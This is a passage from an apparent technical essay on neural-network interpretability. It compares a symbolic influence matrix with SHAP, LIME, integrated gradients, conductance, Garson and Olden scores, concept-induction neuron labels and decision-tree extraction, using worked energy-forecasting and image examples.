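More categories reduce the loss, and Collins, Ogundimu and colleagues (2016) measured by how much in *Quantifying the impact of different approaches for handling continuous predictors*. They built models of hip-fracture risk from the records of women in England and tested them on women in Scotland. The models used age and body mass index either as continuous values or split into equally sized groups. The table gives the c-index, the proportion of comparable pairs of patients that a model ranks correctly. Guessing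 would score 0.5. The results are averages over 200 models, each developed on a sample with 2,000 fractures.

| Age and body mass index | c-index in Scotland |
|---|---|
| Continuous | 0.888 |
| Five groups | 0.875 |
| Four groups | 0.863 |
| Three groups | 0.839 |
| Two groups | 0.786 |

The symbolic matrix uses four marks, and dividing values into four groups loses about a quarter as much information as dividing them into two. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, likewise accept that the loss with four or five groups "can be quite small". The matrix probably loses more than the table suggests, because its groups are far from equal in size. Circles fill 102 of its 192 cells, and only 14 cells have three stars.

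The medical researchers analyzed the grouped data, whereas Linear Lens calculates its entropies, neuron classes and regressions from the shares and adds the symbols afterwards. The loss of detail therefore affects readers who work from the symbols alone, for example by counting stars to find the most influential feature in a layer.

The warning against choosing boundaries after seeing the data does apply here. Royston and his co-authors report that picking the cut-off with the most significant result raises the false positive rate from the nominal 5% to between 25% and 50%. A researcher who moved the boundaries until each neuron's row matched its class would produce a matrix that made the network look more orderly than it is. Fixing the boundaries before seeing the data would prevent this.

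### When a coarse mark is enough

Some statisticians accept categories for presenting results. Even Altman and Royston grant that grouping may help in tables, and *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms* notes that categorised results seem easier to interpret and are generally easier to report. Gelman and Park, in *Splitting a Predictor at the Upper Quarter or Third*, go further and propose comparing the average outcome in the top third or quarter of a variable with the average in the bottom third or quarter. For uniform and normal distributions, they calculate that this comparison keeps 80% to 90% of the efficiency of a regression, and that three categories recover about half of what a two-way split loses.

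In *Beyond the median split*, Gelman recommends this grouping method for clear exposition, while agreeing that continuous values are best for efficiency. He and Park used it to compare rich and poor voters without making readers follow a regression. McClelland disputes the efficiency figures in an objection that Gelman (2015) published as *Gary McClelland agrees with me that dichotomizing continuous variable is a bad idea*. McClelland argues that the calculation wrongly assumes that the scatter around the fitted line stays constant when the groups replace the full variable, and that the figures hold only if the variable and the outcome are uncorrelated. His objection affects the estimate of lost efficiency more than the case for simple presentation.

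One could also defend coarse marks by arguing that the shares are imprecise, so writing 0.34 would suggest more accuracy than the estimate has. This defence depends on what the share is meant to estimate. For one trained network, the weights are known exactly, and even the shortest building record covers about 4,400 hours, so the averages should be quite stable. Retraining the network from a different random start could change the shares much more, but Danish and colleagues don't report how much they vary between training runs. If a matrix is meant to show what networks generally learn about a building, two decimals may well be too many.

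Sorting the shares into categories does not remove the noise. Royston and his co-authors argue that splitting an imprecise measurement in two does not make it more reliable, because the split lowers its correlation with the true values. With four marks, the noise matters most near the boundaries. If retraining moves a share by 0.02 in either direction, a feature at 0.45 keeps its two stars, but one at 0.30 may have one star after one run and two after the next. Rounding that share to 0.3 would express the same imprecision without changing the number of stars.

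Coarse symbols work best for questions that need only a rough answer. For example, ★★★ beside four circles is enough to show which feature dominates House 1's neuron 17. But if two neurons have the same mark for temperature, a reader needs the numbers to tell whether one depends on it more than the other.

### Other ways to write the same row

Neuron 41 in the four-layer network for House 2 is a harder case. Danish and colleagues describe it as combining temperature and time of day, which have its two largest shares. The table shows its row in several forms, using the borrowed cut-offs of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. The signs are invented because the published shares have none.

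| | Temperature | Hour | Energy use | Day of year | Day of week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence share | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Marks alone | ★★ | ★ | ★ | ★ | ◦ |
| Signed marks | +★★ | +★ | −★ | −★ | +◦ |
| Marks with published cut-offs | ★★ (0.30–0.59) | ★ (0.10–0.29) | ★ (0.10–0.29) | ★ (0.10–0.29) | ◦ (under 0.10) |
| Marks with numbers | ★★ 0.34 | ★ 0.28 | ★ 0.18 | ★ 0.13 | ◦ 0.07 |
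| Shaded table | 34% grey | 28% grey | 18% grey | 13% grey | 7% grey |

A reader who saw only the marks would set temperature apart and group hour with energy use and day of year. Danish and colleagues read the neuron differently. Signed marks have the same fault, though they add the direction of each influence. They would also need an extra symbol for features whose hourly weights have mixed signs.

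Publishing the cut-offs doesn't change the marks, but it lets readers see that the hour's share could be as high as 0.29. The cut-offs would take up one line under the matrix instead of a bracket in every cell, and would let other researchers draw comparable matrices. There is little reason to leave them out, whichever marks a display uses.

Putting the number beside the mark removes the fourth loss completely, because the reader can see that 0.28 is close to 0.34 and well above 0.13. The mark then only guides the eye. Adding numbers works for a handful of neurons in a report, but in a layer of 512 it would bring back the clutter that the symbolic matrix was meant to avoid.

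A shaded table works better for a large layer. Larger shares get darker cells, so there are no boundaries to choose and 0.29 looks almost the same as 0.31. Two colours could also show the sign. Readers can't recover an exact share from a shade, and similar tones are hard to compare across a wide table, so the shares would still have to be available in a file or an appendix.

Averaging and dividing by the total remove information that none of these formats restores. Restoring it requires extra information, such as the neuron's total influence next to its outgoing weights and a range beside each average. For the seasonal neuron described earlier, the temperature cell could show 0.50 (0.17–0.64), so the reader would see that the value differs greatly between winter and summer.

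## How does the symbolic matrix differ from SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients?

The numbers behind the stars are closely related to SHAP values. For a single neuron, the product of an input and its weight is the value that integrated gradients gives when the baseline is zero. The main differences from SHAP are that Linear Lens explains neurons instead of forecasts and measures each feature from zero instead of from an average. Either difference can reverse the order of the features.

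### Three ways to divide one output

Suppose a cooling unit uses either the energy the weather calls for or the most it can deliver, whichever is smaller. If the weather calls for 1 kWh and the unit can deliver 3 kWh, it uses 1 kWh. If either amount were zero, it would use nothing, so it isn't obvious how much of the 1 kWh is due to demand and how much to capacity. Sundararajan and colleagues use the same function and values, without the cooling unit, to show that integrated gradients and Shapley averaging can divide an output differently.

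SHAP gives feature $j$ the value

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is any subset of $F$ without $j$, and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. Software usually estimates $v(S)$ by filling in the unknown features with values from a background sample. The fraction is the proportion of feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$.

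Suppose the background for the cooling unit is a single case with demand and capacity both at zero. Adding demand first changes nothing because capacity is still zero. Adding capacity then raises the output to 1, so capacity gets the whole increase. In the opposite order, demand gets the whole increase. Averaging over the two orders gives each input 0.5.

Six features have 64 subsets, but the energy networks' 144 separate inputs have about $2 \times 10^{43}$, so software has to estimate SHAP values from a selection of subsets.

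LIME fits a simple formula $g$ to the model $f$ by minimising

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Each $z$ is an altered copy of the input $x$, and $z'$ records which parts of $x$ remain in it. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ falls as the distance $D$ between $x$ and $z$ grows, at a rate set by $\sigma$. The penalty $\Omega$ enforces Ribeiro and colleagues' cap on the number of features.

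The cooling unit has four possible copies, with both demand and capacity present, only demand, only capacity, or neither. Their outputs are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Suppose their weights are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. The best-fitting formula is −0.44, plus 0.67 if demand is present, plus 0.67 if capacity is present. It gives 0.89 when both are present, although the true output is 1. Depending on $\sigma$, the two coefficients can be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.

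No linear formula can reproduce "whichever is smaller". Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have no faithful linear explanation if it is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained. They suggest measuring how well the linear explanation matches the model on the altered copies of that case and showing the result to the user.

Lundberg and Lee found that the same kind of regression returns SHAP values with different weights, and they call this version Kernel SHAP. It gives infinite weight to the copy with everything present and the copy with nothing present, which forces the formula to be exact for both. The formula then gives demand and capacity 0.5 each.

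Integrated gradients uses the model's gradient, the rate at which its output changes as one input changes:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x) = (x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

$F$ is the model, $x'$ is the baseline input, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), demand is always the smaller amount, so adding a little capacity never changes the output. Demand therefore gets the full 1 kWh and capacity gets 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer this result to an even split.

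Using only the gradient at the input would be simpler, but it fails where the output has levelled off. The function $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays flat after that. At $x=2$ its gradient is 0, so this method would attribute none of the rise to the input, whereas integrated gradients attributes the full rise of 1. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations along the line are enough.

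Sundararajan and colleagues also tried to show that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They offer four new sets of axioms, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies within a class of methods. A reader who doesn't accept those axioms still has no mathematical reason to prefer integrated gradients to SHAP.

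### The attribution behind the stars

A neuron's pre-activation is much simpler than the cooling unit, because it is a weighted sum. Its gradient with respect to feature $j$ is the weight $w_j$ everywhere on the path, so the integral is just $w_j$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x) = (x_j-x'_j)\,w_j$$

With a baseline of zero, this is $x_jw_j$, the product that Linear Lens uses. In the earlier examples, the warm hour's products add up to 0.83, the difference between the neuron's pre-activation of 0.53 and its pre-activation of −0.30 when all inputs are zero.

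The symbolic matrix is therefore a numerical attribution that Linear Lens has made absolute, averaged, scaled and sorted into marks.

Danish and colleagues describe gradient-based attribution as a surface-level link between inputs and outputs, and warn that gradients can be noisy or unstable in deep or recurrent networks. Neither criticism applies to the gradient of a first-layer pre-activation, which is a fixed weight. Linear Lens avoids both problems because it explains that pre-activation instead of the network's output, and integrated gradients would avoid them too if applied to the same neuron.

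The link also gives Danish and colleagues a better argument for measuring before the activation function than the one they make from monotonicity. Suppose one applies integrated gradients to the activation $\phi(p)$ instead, with the same zero baseline. If $p_0$ is the pre-activation at that baseline, the result is

$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x) = x_jw_j \times \frac{\phi(p)-\phi(p_0)}{p-p_0}$$

The fraction is the same for every feature, so it doesn't change their proportions. In the warm hour it is 0.64, which turns the products into the contributions that LRP-0 gave earlier.

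Averaging over several hours can still change the proportions, because each hour has its own fraction. In the cool hour, the neuron is inactive at both the baseline and the actual input, so the fraction is 0. Averaged over the two hours, temperature's share is 0.72 at the activation and 0.61 at the pre-activation.

In deeper layers, the inputs are activations, so the baseline is a layer in which every upstream neuron has an activation of 0. There may be no real or invented hour that produces these activations. For example, an upstream neuron with a bias of 0.3 has an activation of 0.3 even when all the features are zero.

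### A December reversal

For a weighted sum of independent features, SHAP also reduces to a short formula. Whenever feature $j$ joins the known features, its actual value replaces its average, and the sum changes by the same amount in every ordering:

$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j-\bar{x}_j)$$

$\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's average in the background sample. The contributions start from the average output. (Lundberg and Lee print the bias $b$ as the starting value, but the contributions would then not add up to the prediction unless the weighted averages happened to cancel.)

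Replacing $x_j$ with $x_j-\bar{x}_j$ can reverse a ranking. For example, a hypothetical neuron might add the scaled day of the year and the scaled temperature, each with a weight of 1. In a sample of December hours, the scaled day is spread evenly between 0.92 and 1.00, and the scaled temperature is spread evenly and independently between 0.10 and 0.50.

The average products are 0.96 for day of the year and 0.30 for temperature, which gives influence shares of 0.76 and 0.24. SHAP, using the same December hours as its background, measures how far each feature is from its December average. If the values are evenly spread, the average distance is a quarter of the range, or 0.02 for day of the year and 0.10 for temperature. This gives shares of 0.17 and 0.83.

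For one hour on a cold day in late December, day of the year might be 0.98 and temperature 0.15. The products of weight and input are 0.98 and 0.15, so most of the pre-activation of 1.13 comes from the date. The SHAP values, +0.02 and −0.15, show that this hour is 0.13 below the December average of 1.26 because of the cold. An operator who wants to know why today differs from last week needs the SHAP values.

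Using the whole year as the background changes the ranking again. If both features average 0.50 over the year, December's SHAP values average +0.46 for day of the year and −0.20 for temperature. Their shares by absolute size are 0.70 and 0.30. The date ranks first because SHAP now compares December with a typical hour of the year, and the end of December is as far as possible from the middle of the calendar.

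| Measure for the December hours | Day of year | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Influence share | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Share of mean absolute SHAP, December background | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Share of mean absolute SHAP, whole-year background | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Influence share, with the days counted backwards | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The whole-year figures treat date and temperature as independent, although they are related. Lundberg and Lee's full definition of SHAP values uses the expected output given the known features. Knowing that it is December lowers the expected temperature, so that definition would attribute some of the cold's effect to the date.

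The last row of the table is for the same neuron, but with data that records how much of the year is left instead of how much has passed. The network could compute the same pre-activation with a weight of −1 and a larger bias. But the scaled values for December would lie between 0 and 0.08, and the average product would be 0.04 in size. The influence share would therefore drop from 0.76 to 0.12, while the SHAP values would not change.

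Influence shares therefore depend on where each feature's zero is. With min–max scaling, zero is the coldest recorded hour for temperature and presumably midnight for hour of the day. The zero for day of the week is also arbitrary, since a week could start on Sunday or Monday, yet the choice can change three stars to one.

The reversal comes more from the choice of reference point than from the method. Integrated gradients with the December averages as its baseline gives the same values as SHAP for this neuron. LIME, if fitted directly to the feature values, uses no such reference point and recovers the two weights of 1, which would make the features equally important. Linear Lens could also subtract each feature's average before multiplying by the weight. It would still use only recorded inputs and trained weights, and the shares would no longer depend on how the calendar is coded.

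### From a neuron to the forecast

An input's influence on a neuron can differ greatly from its influence on the forecast. In an invented network with two hidden neurons, neuron A's pre-activation is 0.8 times temperature plus 0.4 times energy use, and neuron B's is 0.8 times temperature plus 0.2 times hour. Neither neuron has a bias, and ReLU leaves both values unchanged because the inputs are never negative. The forecast is A's activation minus B's, so temperature cancels out.

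If each feature averages 0.5, temperature has an influence share of 0.67 in A and 0.80 in B. Under the borrowed cut-offs, ★★★ starts at 0.60, so temperature gets three stars in both rows. But the forecast doesn't depend on temperature, because B subtracts exactly what A adds.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, developed a numerical method that exposes such cancellations. Their measure, conductance, is the part of a feature's integrated gradient that passes through a particular hidden neuron $y$:

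$$\mathrm{Cond}_j^{\,y}(x) = (x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

The formula multiplies the neuron's sensitivity to the feature by the forecast's sensitivity to the neuron. For an hour with temperature at 0.5, energy use at 0.6 and hour at 0.5, a zero baseline gives:

| | Temperature | Energy use | Hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through neuron A | +0.40 | +0.24 | 0 | +0.64 |
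| Through neuron B | −0.40 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| Forecast | 0 | +0.24 | −0.10 | +0.14 |

The table has the same layout as the symbolic matrix, with a row for each neuron and a column for each feature, but its entries can be added up, unlike the matrix's. Each column total is the feature's integrated gradient for the forecast, and each row total is the neuron's conductance. The conductances of a whole layer add up to the difference between the forecast and the baseline forecast.

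One of Dhamdhere and colleagues' objections to judging neurons by their activations is that an activation can't be negative after ReLU, even if the neuron lowers the output. Neuron B, for example, has an activation of 0.50 but a conductance of −0.50.

One test of conductance used an image-recognition network with 5,484 filters, each a group of neurons that look for the same pattern in different parts of a picture. Across 100 images, removing the filters with the highest conductance one at a time changed the network's answer after an average of 3.7 removals. Removing the ten filters that ranked highest on a rival measure, internal influence, changed the answer for only five of the images.

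Dhamdhere and colleagues also measured how well each score matched the effect of removing a single filter. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance, 0.07 for activation and 0.92 for activation multiplied by its gradient. They regard the test as biased towards the last measure because removing one filter at a time is much like taking a gradient. In another test, they used each score to choose the top five filters for telling apart five kinds of image. Over four such tasks, classifiers using the filters chosen by conductance were right 69% of the time, against 57% for activation times gradient and 47% for activation alone.

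Large activations were therefore a poor guide to which filters mattered, and the same could be true of neurons in the energy networks.

The removal tests stopped at 100 images because conductance was slow to calculate. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) showed that a neuron's total conductance equals a path integral over the neuron's own values, so it can be calculated without first finding the conductance for every input feature.

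*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) notes that the same calculation extends to a sequence of neurons in several layers. This would provide the formula for pathway strength that Linear Lens lacks. Each path from temperature through the layers to the forecast would have a signed number, and the numbers for all the paths would add up to the difference between the forecast and the network's output for the baseline input. However, the network would have to process artificial inputs between the baseline and the recorded hour, which Danish and colleagues set out to avoid.

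### Garson's and Olden's scores

Researchers were combining weights into importance scores long before SHAP. Garson proposed one in 1991 for networks with a single hidden layer. Accounts of the formula vary slightly, but a common version is

$$G_j = \frac{1}{\sum_i |V_i|}\sum_i |V_i|\,\frac{|W_{i,j}|}{\sum_{j'}|W_{i,j'}|}$$

$W_{i,j}$ is hidden neuron $i$'s weight for feature $j$, and $V_i$ is the weight that connects the neuron to the output. The last fraction is a first-layer influence share without the average input sizes. The two would be identical if all the features had the same average size. Unlike the symbolic matrix, Garson's score then combines the rows, so that neurons with stronger connections to the output count for more.

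In the network with neurons A and B, Garson's score is 0.73 for temperature, 0.17 for energy use and 0.10 for hour, so temperature ranks first even though it has no effect on the forecast. According to RDocumentation, an online reference for the programming language R, the original score is an absolute magnitude between 0 and 1 and can't show the direction of an effect. Cancellation is a worse problem because it can make the ranking wrong.

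Olden's score keeps the signs:

$$O_j = \sum_i W_{i,j}\,V_i$$

This is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 for temperature, +0.4 for energy use and −0.2 for hour. Keeping the signs lets opposite effects cancel before anyone judges their size. Documentation on CRAN, the archive of R packages, gives this as a reason to prefer the signed score to Garson's, whose absolute magnitudes can mislead.

The method also works for networks with several hidden layers. Multiplying the weight matrices adds up every path at once, including the tens of thousands in a three-layer energy network.

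Olden, Joy and Death (2004) compared such scores in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, using simulated data so that they knew each variable's true importance. The signed products of weights recovered the correct ranking, while the other methods identified only the first few variables at best. This contradicted a comparison that the same journal had published the year before.

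Olden's score is only a rough guide to a modern network, because it ignores the data and the nonlinear functions. A neuron that never activates would have its weights counted in full, although its conductance would be 0. The scores also have no natural unit, and the CRAN documentation advises against comparing them between models.

### Which questions each method can answer

Suppose one network has a single neuron that adds temperature and energy use, and another has a separate neuron for each feature and adds the two activations. If the inputs are never negative, the two networks always make the same forecast. SHAP and integrated gradients give identical attributions for both, but their symbolic matrices differ. The first network's matrix has one row with stars for both features, and the second's has two rows, each with ★★★ for one feature.

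Sundararajan and colleagues consider it a fault if an explanation of a model's output depends on how the network computes that output. The symbolic matrix describes the network's parts, so it makes sense for the matrix to depend on how the network computes its output. An engineer who wants to compare how two networks encode temperature can't do that from explanations of their forecasts.

| Question | Method |
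|---|---|
| Which features supply most of neuron 17's input over the year? | Influence shares or the symbolic matrix |
| How many neurons in a layer draw mainly on temperature? | Influence shares or the symbolic matrix |
| Why is tomorrow's 3 p.m. forecast higher than the average forecast? | SHAP |
| Roughly how would this forecast change if the hour were slightly warmer? | LIME fitted to the feature values |
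| Through which neurons did temperature raise or lower this forecast? | Conductance |
| What drives the output of a model whose owner keeps the weights secret? | SHAP or LIME |

When SHAP and integrated gradients are applied to forecasts, only the matrix answers the first two questions. But either method could explain a pre-activation instead, and would then answer both questions with signs and sizes included. The matrix can't answer the last question because it needs the model's weights. It also needs neurons, so unlike LIME, it can't describe a random forest.

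The matrix takes little computation to produce, however. Danish and colleagues state that the work grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons and features, and the method requires no additional runs on altered inputs. An engineer could use the matrix to scan a whole layer and then calculate conductance for the few neurons that look odd.

### Readable features instead of readable marks

The symbolic matrix keeps the model's own inputs as its columns and replaces the numbers with symbols, whereas *Latent SHAP* (Bitton, Malach and colleagues, 2022) keeps the numbers and replaces the features. Its main example is a network that judges from a photograph whether a celebrity is attractive. Ordinary SHAP colours groups of pixels, which doesn't tell a viewer much. Latent SHAP gives a number to each of 39 traits, such as smiling or wearing earrings.

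SHAP can work with readable features, but it has to run the model on combinations of them that may not exist. To find the effect of a smile, it would need the pixels of the same face without one. Listing the traits in a photograph is fairly easy, but it is harder to produce a photograph that matches an altered list.

Latent SHAP only has to identify traits in images, which is easier than generating images from traits. It alters the pixels, runs the model on the altered images and records the outputs. A second network then lists the traits in each altered image. To estimate the output for a face with a given combination of traits, the method averages the recorded outputs, giving most weight to the images whose traits are closest to that combination. The usual SHAP regression then assigns each trait a value.

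Bitton and colleagues checked the method on simulated data for which the reverse conversion was possible, so that they could calculate the correct SHAP values. With 200 background samples and an accurate conversion, the cosine similarity between the method's values and the correct ones averaged 0.93, where 1 means that the two sets of values are in the same proportions. The similarity fell as they added errors to the conversion.

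The photographs had no such check, and the network that listed the traits was imperfect, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.83. The results also depended on the size of the background sample. For one face, "high cheekbones" was the seventh most important trait with 50 background images but was not in the top nine with 150.

Such a translation is less necessary for the energy networks, since temperature and hour of the day are already readable. But they have 24 values of each, and a building operator might prefer a single number for "heatwave" or "exam week". Latent SHAP could provide one if somebody wrote a rule for recognising a heatwave in the records. The accuracy would depend on that rule and on whether the altered records included anything like a heatwave.

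## What other readable forms can activations take?

A reader can interpret a star in the symbolic matrix because its column has a name, such as "temperature", that means the same thing in every record. Pixels have no such fixed meaning, since the same pixel may show sky in one photograph and a kitchen tap in the next. To describe networks that work on images or text, researchers have used other symbols, including decision trees, logical formulas and names for whatever activates a neuron.

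*Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviewed 273 studies from 2017 to mid-2025 that combine symbols with deep networks. Rule sets and decision trees were the most common forms of explanation, and few of the studies tested their explanations on people.

### Names for neurons

Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, named neurons with a method called concept induction. Their network sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as bathroom, highway and street, and got 86% of its validation images right. Its last hidden layer has 64 neurons. The procedure for each neuron has four steps:

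1. Run 1,370 photographs through the network and record the neuron's activations.
2. Put the photographs that reach at least 80% of the neuron's highest activation in a positive group, and those that reach at most 20% in a negative group.
3. Give a logical reasoner both groups, a list of the objects in each photograph, and a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. The reasoner looks for a class, or a combination of classes, that fits the positive photographs but not the negative ones.
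4. Search Google Images for the proposed name and check how many of the new pictures activate the neuron.

For neuron 1, the reasoner proposed "cross_walk". Of 186 new pictures found under that name, 165 (89%) activated the neuron, compared with 29% of the pictures found under other names. The researchers had held back another 47 crosswalk pictures, and 43 of those also activated the neuron.

Dalal and colleagues consider a name confirmed if at least 80% of its pictures activate the neuron. By that rule they confirmed names for 20 of the 64 neurons, or 31%. Fourteen neurons were dead, meaning they never activated for any photograph. Of the other 50, 40% had confirmed names. In a further test on the held-back pictures, 19 of the 20 neurons had significantly higher activations for their own pictures than for the rest. The exception was neuron 0, named "building", which activated for 81% of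 the building pictures but also for 73% of the others.

The reasoner scores each name by its coverage, the proportion of photographs that the name sorts into the right group. Coverage was at least 0.96 for every neuron, but it did little to predict which names would hold up on new pictures. The name "paper_towels, jar" had a coverage of 0.999 for neuron 60, yet none of its 87 new pictures activated that neuron. High coverage is easy to get when the positive group is small. With 10 positive photographs and 990 negative ones, a class that fits no photograph would score 0.99.

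The 80% rule is also lenient, because it ignores how the neuron responds to other pictures. Neuron 43, "central_reservation" (the strip between the two sides of a highway), activated for 96% of its own pictures and 85% of the others. Any name would pass for a neuron that activated for every picture. The activation threshold also seems low. One caption gives it as 80% of the neuron's maximum, but the same percentages appear later in the article for any activation above zero.

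Dalal and colleagues tried two other ways of finding names. In one, they gave the language model GPT-4 the objects from both groups of photographs and asked what set the positive group apart. In the other, they used CLIP-Dissect, an existing method, to select names from 20,000 common English words. CLIP-Dissect uses a model trained to match pictures to text.

| Source of the names | Neurons with a confirmed name | Distinct confirmed names | Neurons that passed the further test |
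|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 14 | 25 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 5 | 8 |

The researchers prefer concept induction because it produced more distinct names and its reasoning can be traced. GPT-4 named more neurons, but often gave several neurons the same broad name. It called neuron 1 "Street Scene", and 92% of the pictures found under that name activated the neuron, compared with 30% of other pictures. The name "cross_walk" did about as well for the same neuron, so a confirmed name may not be the only one that fits. People found GPT-4's names easier to understand than those from concept induction, such as "flusher, soap_dish", but names written by humans did better than either.

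### Error margins

Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, had already proposed a measure of false alarms. The error margin of a neuron's name is the percentage of pictures without the named thing that still activate the neuron above a chosen threshold. They estimated the margins from pictures from Google, then checked them on 1,050 photographs from ADE20K, the collection used to train the network, after paid workers had added missing object labels.

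| Name | Google, above 20% of maximum | ADE20K, above 20% | Google, above 40% | ADE20K, above 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cross_walk | 6.8% | 16.4% | 1.5% | 9.8% |
| buffet | 12.4% | 25.8% | 3.7% | 9.5% |
| central_reservation | 58.0% | 34.3% | 19.7% | 14.9% |
| skyscraper (four neurons together) | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.2% |

The researchers conclude that the Google estimates hold or even improve for the ADE20K photographs. This is mostly true at the 20% threshold, where the margin was lower for 28 of the 33 names. At the 40% threshold, it was lower for only 18 and higher for 15, yet the researchers count 21 names as having passed a test for lower margins. Their final test used only the names that had passed, which makes a favourable result more likely.

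Using several neurons together reduces false alarms. Neuron 22 alone activated for 99% of the skyscraper pictures and 55% of the others. Requiring neurons 22, 26, 54 and 63 to activate together lowered those figures to 81% and 13%, so the group misses about a fifth of the skyscrapers. It would miss at least as many at a higher threshold.

The share of detections that are wrong depends on how common the object is as well as on the margin. Dalal and colleagues overlook this when they take the 12.4% margin for "buffet" to mean that at most about 12.4% of detections are wrong. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 photographs show a crosswalk and that neuron 1 passes the 20% threshold for nine of them. With a margin of 6.8%, it would also pass for about 67 of the other 990, so about 67 of the 76 detections, or 88%, would be wrong.

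### Beyond the highest activations

Concept induction takes its positive examples from the top of a neuron's activation range, which is a problem for the names it produces. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small part of its causal effect on the network's output, and that the inputs behind lower activations are often very different from those behind the highest.

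A name based on a neuron's highest activations may therefore be accurate for those activations and still miss most of what the neuron does. Neuron 1 seems to respond to more than crosswalks. The reasoner's third-ranked name for it was "bushes, bush". That name had a coverage of 0.993, compared with 0.994 for "cross_walk", and 48% of the pictures found under "bushes, bush" activated the neuron.

Error margins don't solve this problem, because a higher threshold makes "cross_walk" more reliable by excluding the weaker activations, which may have most of the effect.

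Oikarinen and Weng instead describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. With invented weights, neuron 1 might be

$$a_1 \approx 3.5 \times \text{crosswalk} + 0.9 \times \text{bushes} + 0.6 \times \text{car}$$

where each word stands for how strongly the concept is present in the picture. Such a linear explanation gives up the simplicity of a single name, but it can predict how strongly the neuron will activate for a new picture, and anyone can compare the prediction with the actual activation.

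Descriptions are also hard to score. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) found that many common scores stay the same even after massive changes to the concept labels, so a good score from one of these measures is weak evidence that the description is right. The 2026 results for concept induction show a related weakness in the 80% rule, which neuron 43 passed even though it also activated for most other pictures.

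### Decision trees

A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of questions. *Deriving equivalent symbol-based decision models from feedforward neural networks* (Seidel and Borghoff, 2025) gives the example of a tree that classifies landscapes. Its questions cover temperature (cool or warm), ground (flat or steep) and humidity (wet, medium or dry), and the answers lead to one of seven landscapes, such as swamp, steppe or jungle.

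To derive a tree from a network, they start with a single input and record every neuron's activation. They then work backwards from the output and keep only the connections that matter. Connection $j$ into a neuron matters if

$$\frac{v_jw_j}{\sum_i v_iw_i} \ge \theta \quad\text{and}\quad v_jw_j \ge \varepsilon$$

$v_j$ is the activation or input value arriving over the connection, $w_j$ is the connection's weight, and the sum covers all connections into the neuron. The analyst chooses the thresholds $\theta$ and $\varepsilon$. Each remaining neuron becomes a step in a decision path, marked with the input values that contributed to it. The path ends in the network's decision, and the paths for many inputs combine into one tree.

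In one of their examples, a neuron in the second hidden layer receives relevant signals from two neurons in the first. One of those depends on a single input and the other on two. The step for the second-layer neuron therefore contains a smaller path with two steps, one marked with one input value and the other with two.

The fraction has the same form as the one in LRP-0, so unlike an influence share it keeps the sign. This can change which features appear. For the neuron in the earlier warm-hour example, the products were 1.20 for temperature, 0.05 for hour and −0.42 for energy use, with a total of 0.83. If $\theta$ is 0.3 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, only temperature passes. Energy use drops out because its product is negative, although without it the neuron's activation would be much higher. With absolute values, as in Linear Lens, energy use would have a share of 0.25 for that hour. (Seidel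 and Borghoff do refer to absolute values when they discuss an example, but their formula has none.)

A path can also omit small contributions that matter together. If ten inputs each supply 5% of a neuron's total and $\theta$ is 0.1, the path leaves out all ten, even though together they supply half the total. "Equivalent" in the title is therefore a strong claim. Each path records a decision the network made, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that the combined tree will agree with the network on a new input.

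Seidel and Borghoff built a prototype that reads trained networks from files and displays the resulting trees, and they present it as evidence that the method is feasible. Testing whether a tree is equivalent to its network would require comparing their decisions on inputs that were not used to build the tree.

The landscape tree is readable because each question has only two or three possible answers. Temperature in the energy data is continuous, so it would first have to be divided into ranges, which would bring back the problem of cut-offs, this time in the inputs. The method also doesn't explicitly cover recurrent networks such as the LSTMs that Danish and colleagues used.

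### Formulas with numbers

*Towards Symbolic XAI* (Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, 2024) attaches a number to a logical formula instead of to a feature. The 2025 version argues that rule-based explanations often don't describe the model's decisions faithfully, or else require a model built to explain itself. Symbolic XAI is meant to keep the readable formulas while working with an ordinary trained network.

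The method first divides the model's output among all possible groups of features:

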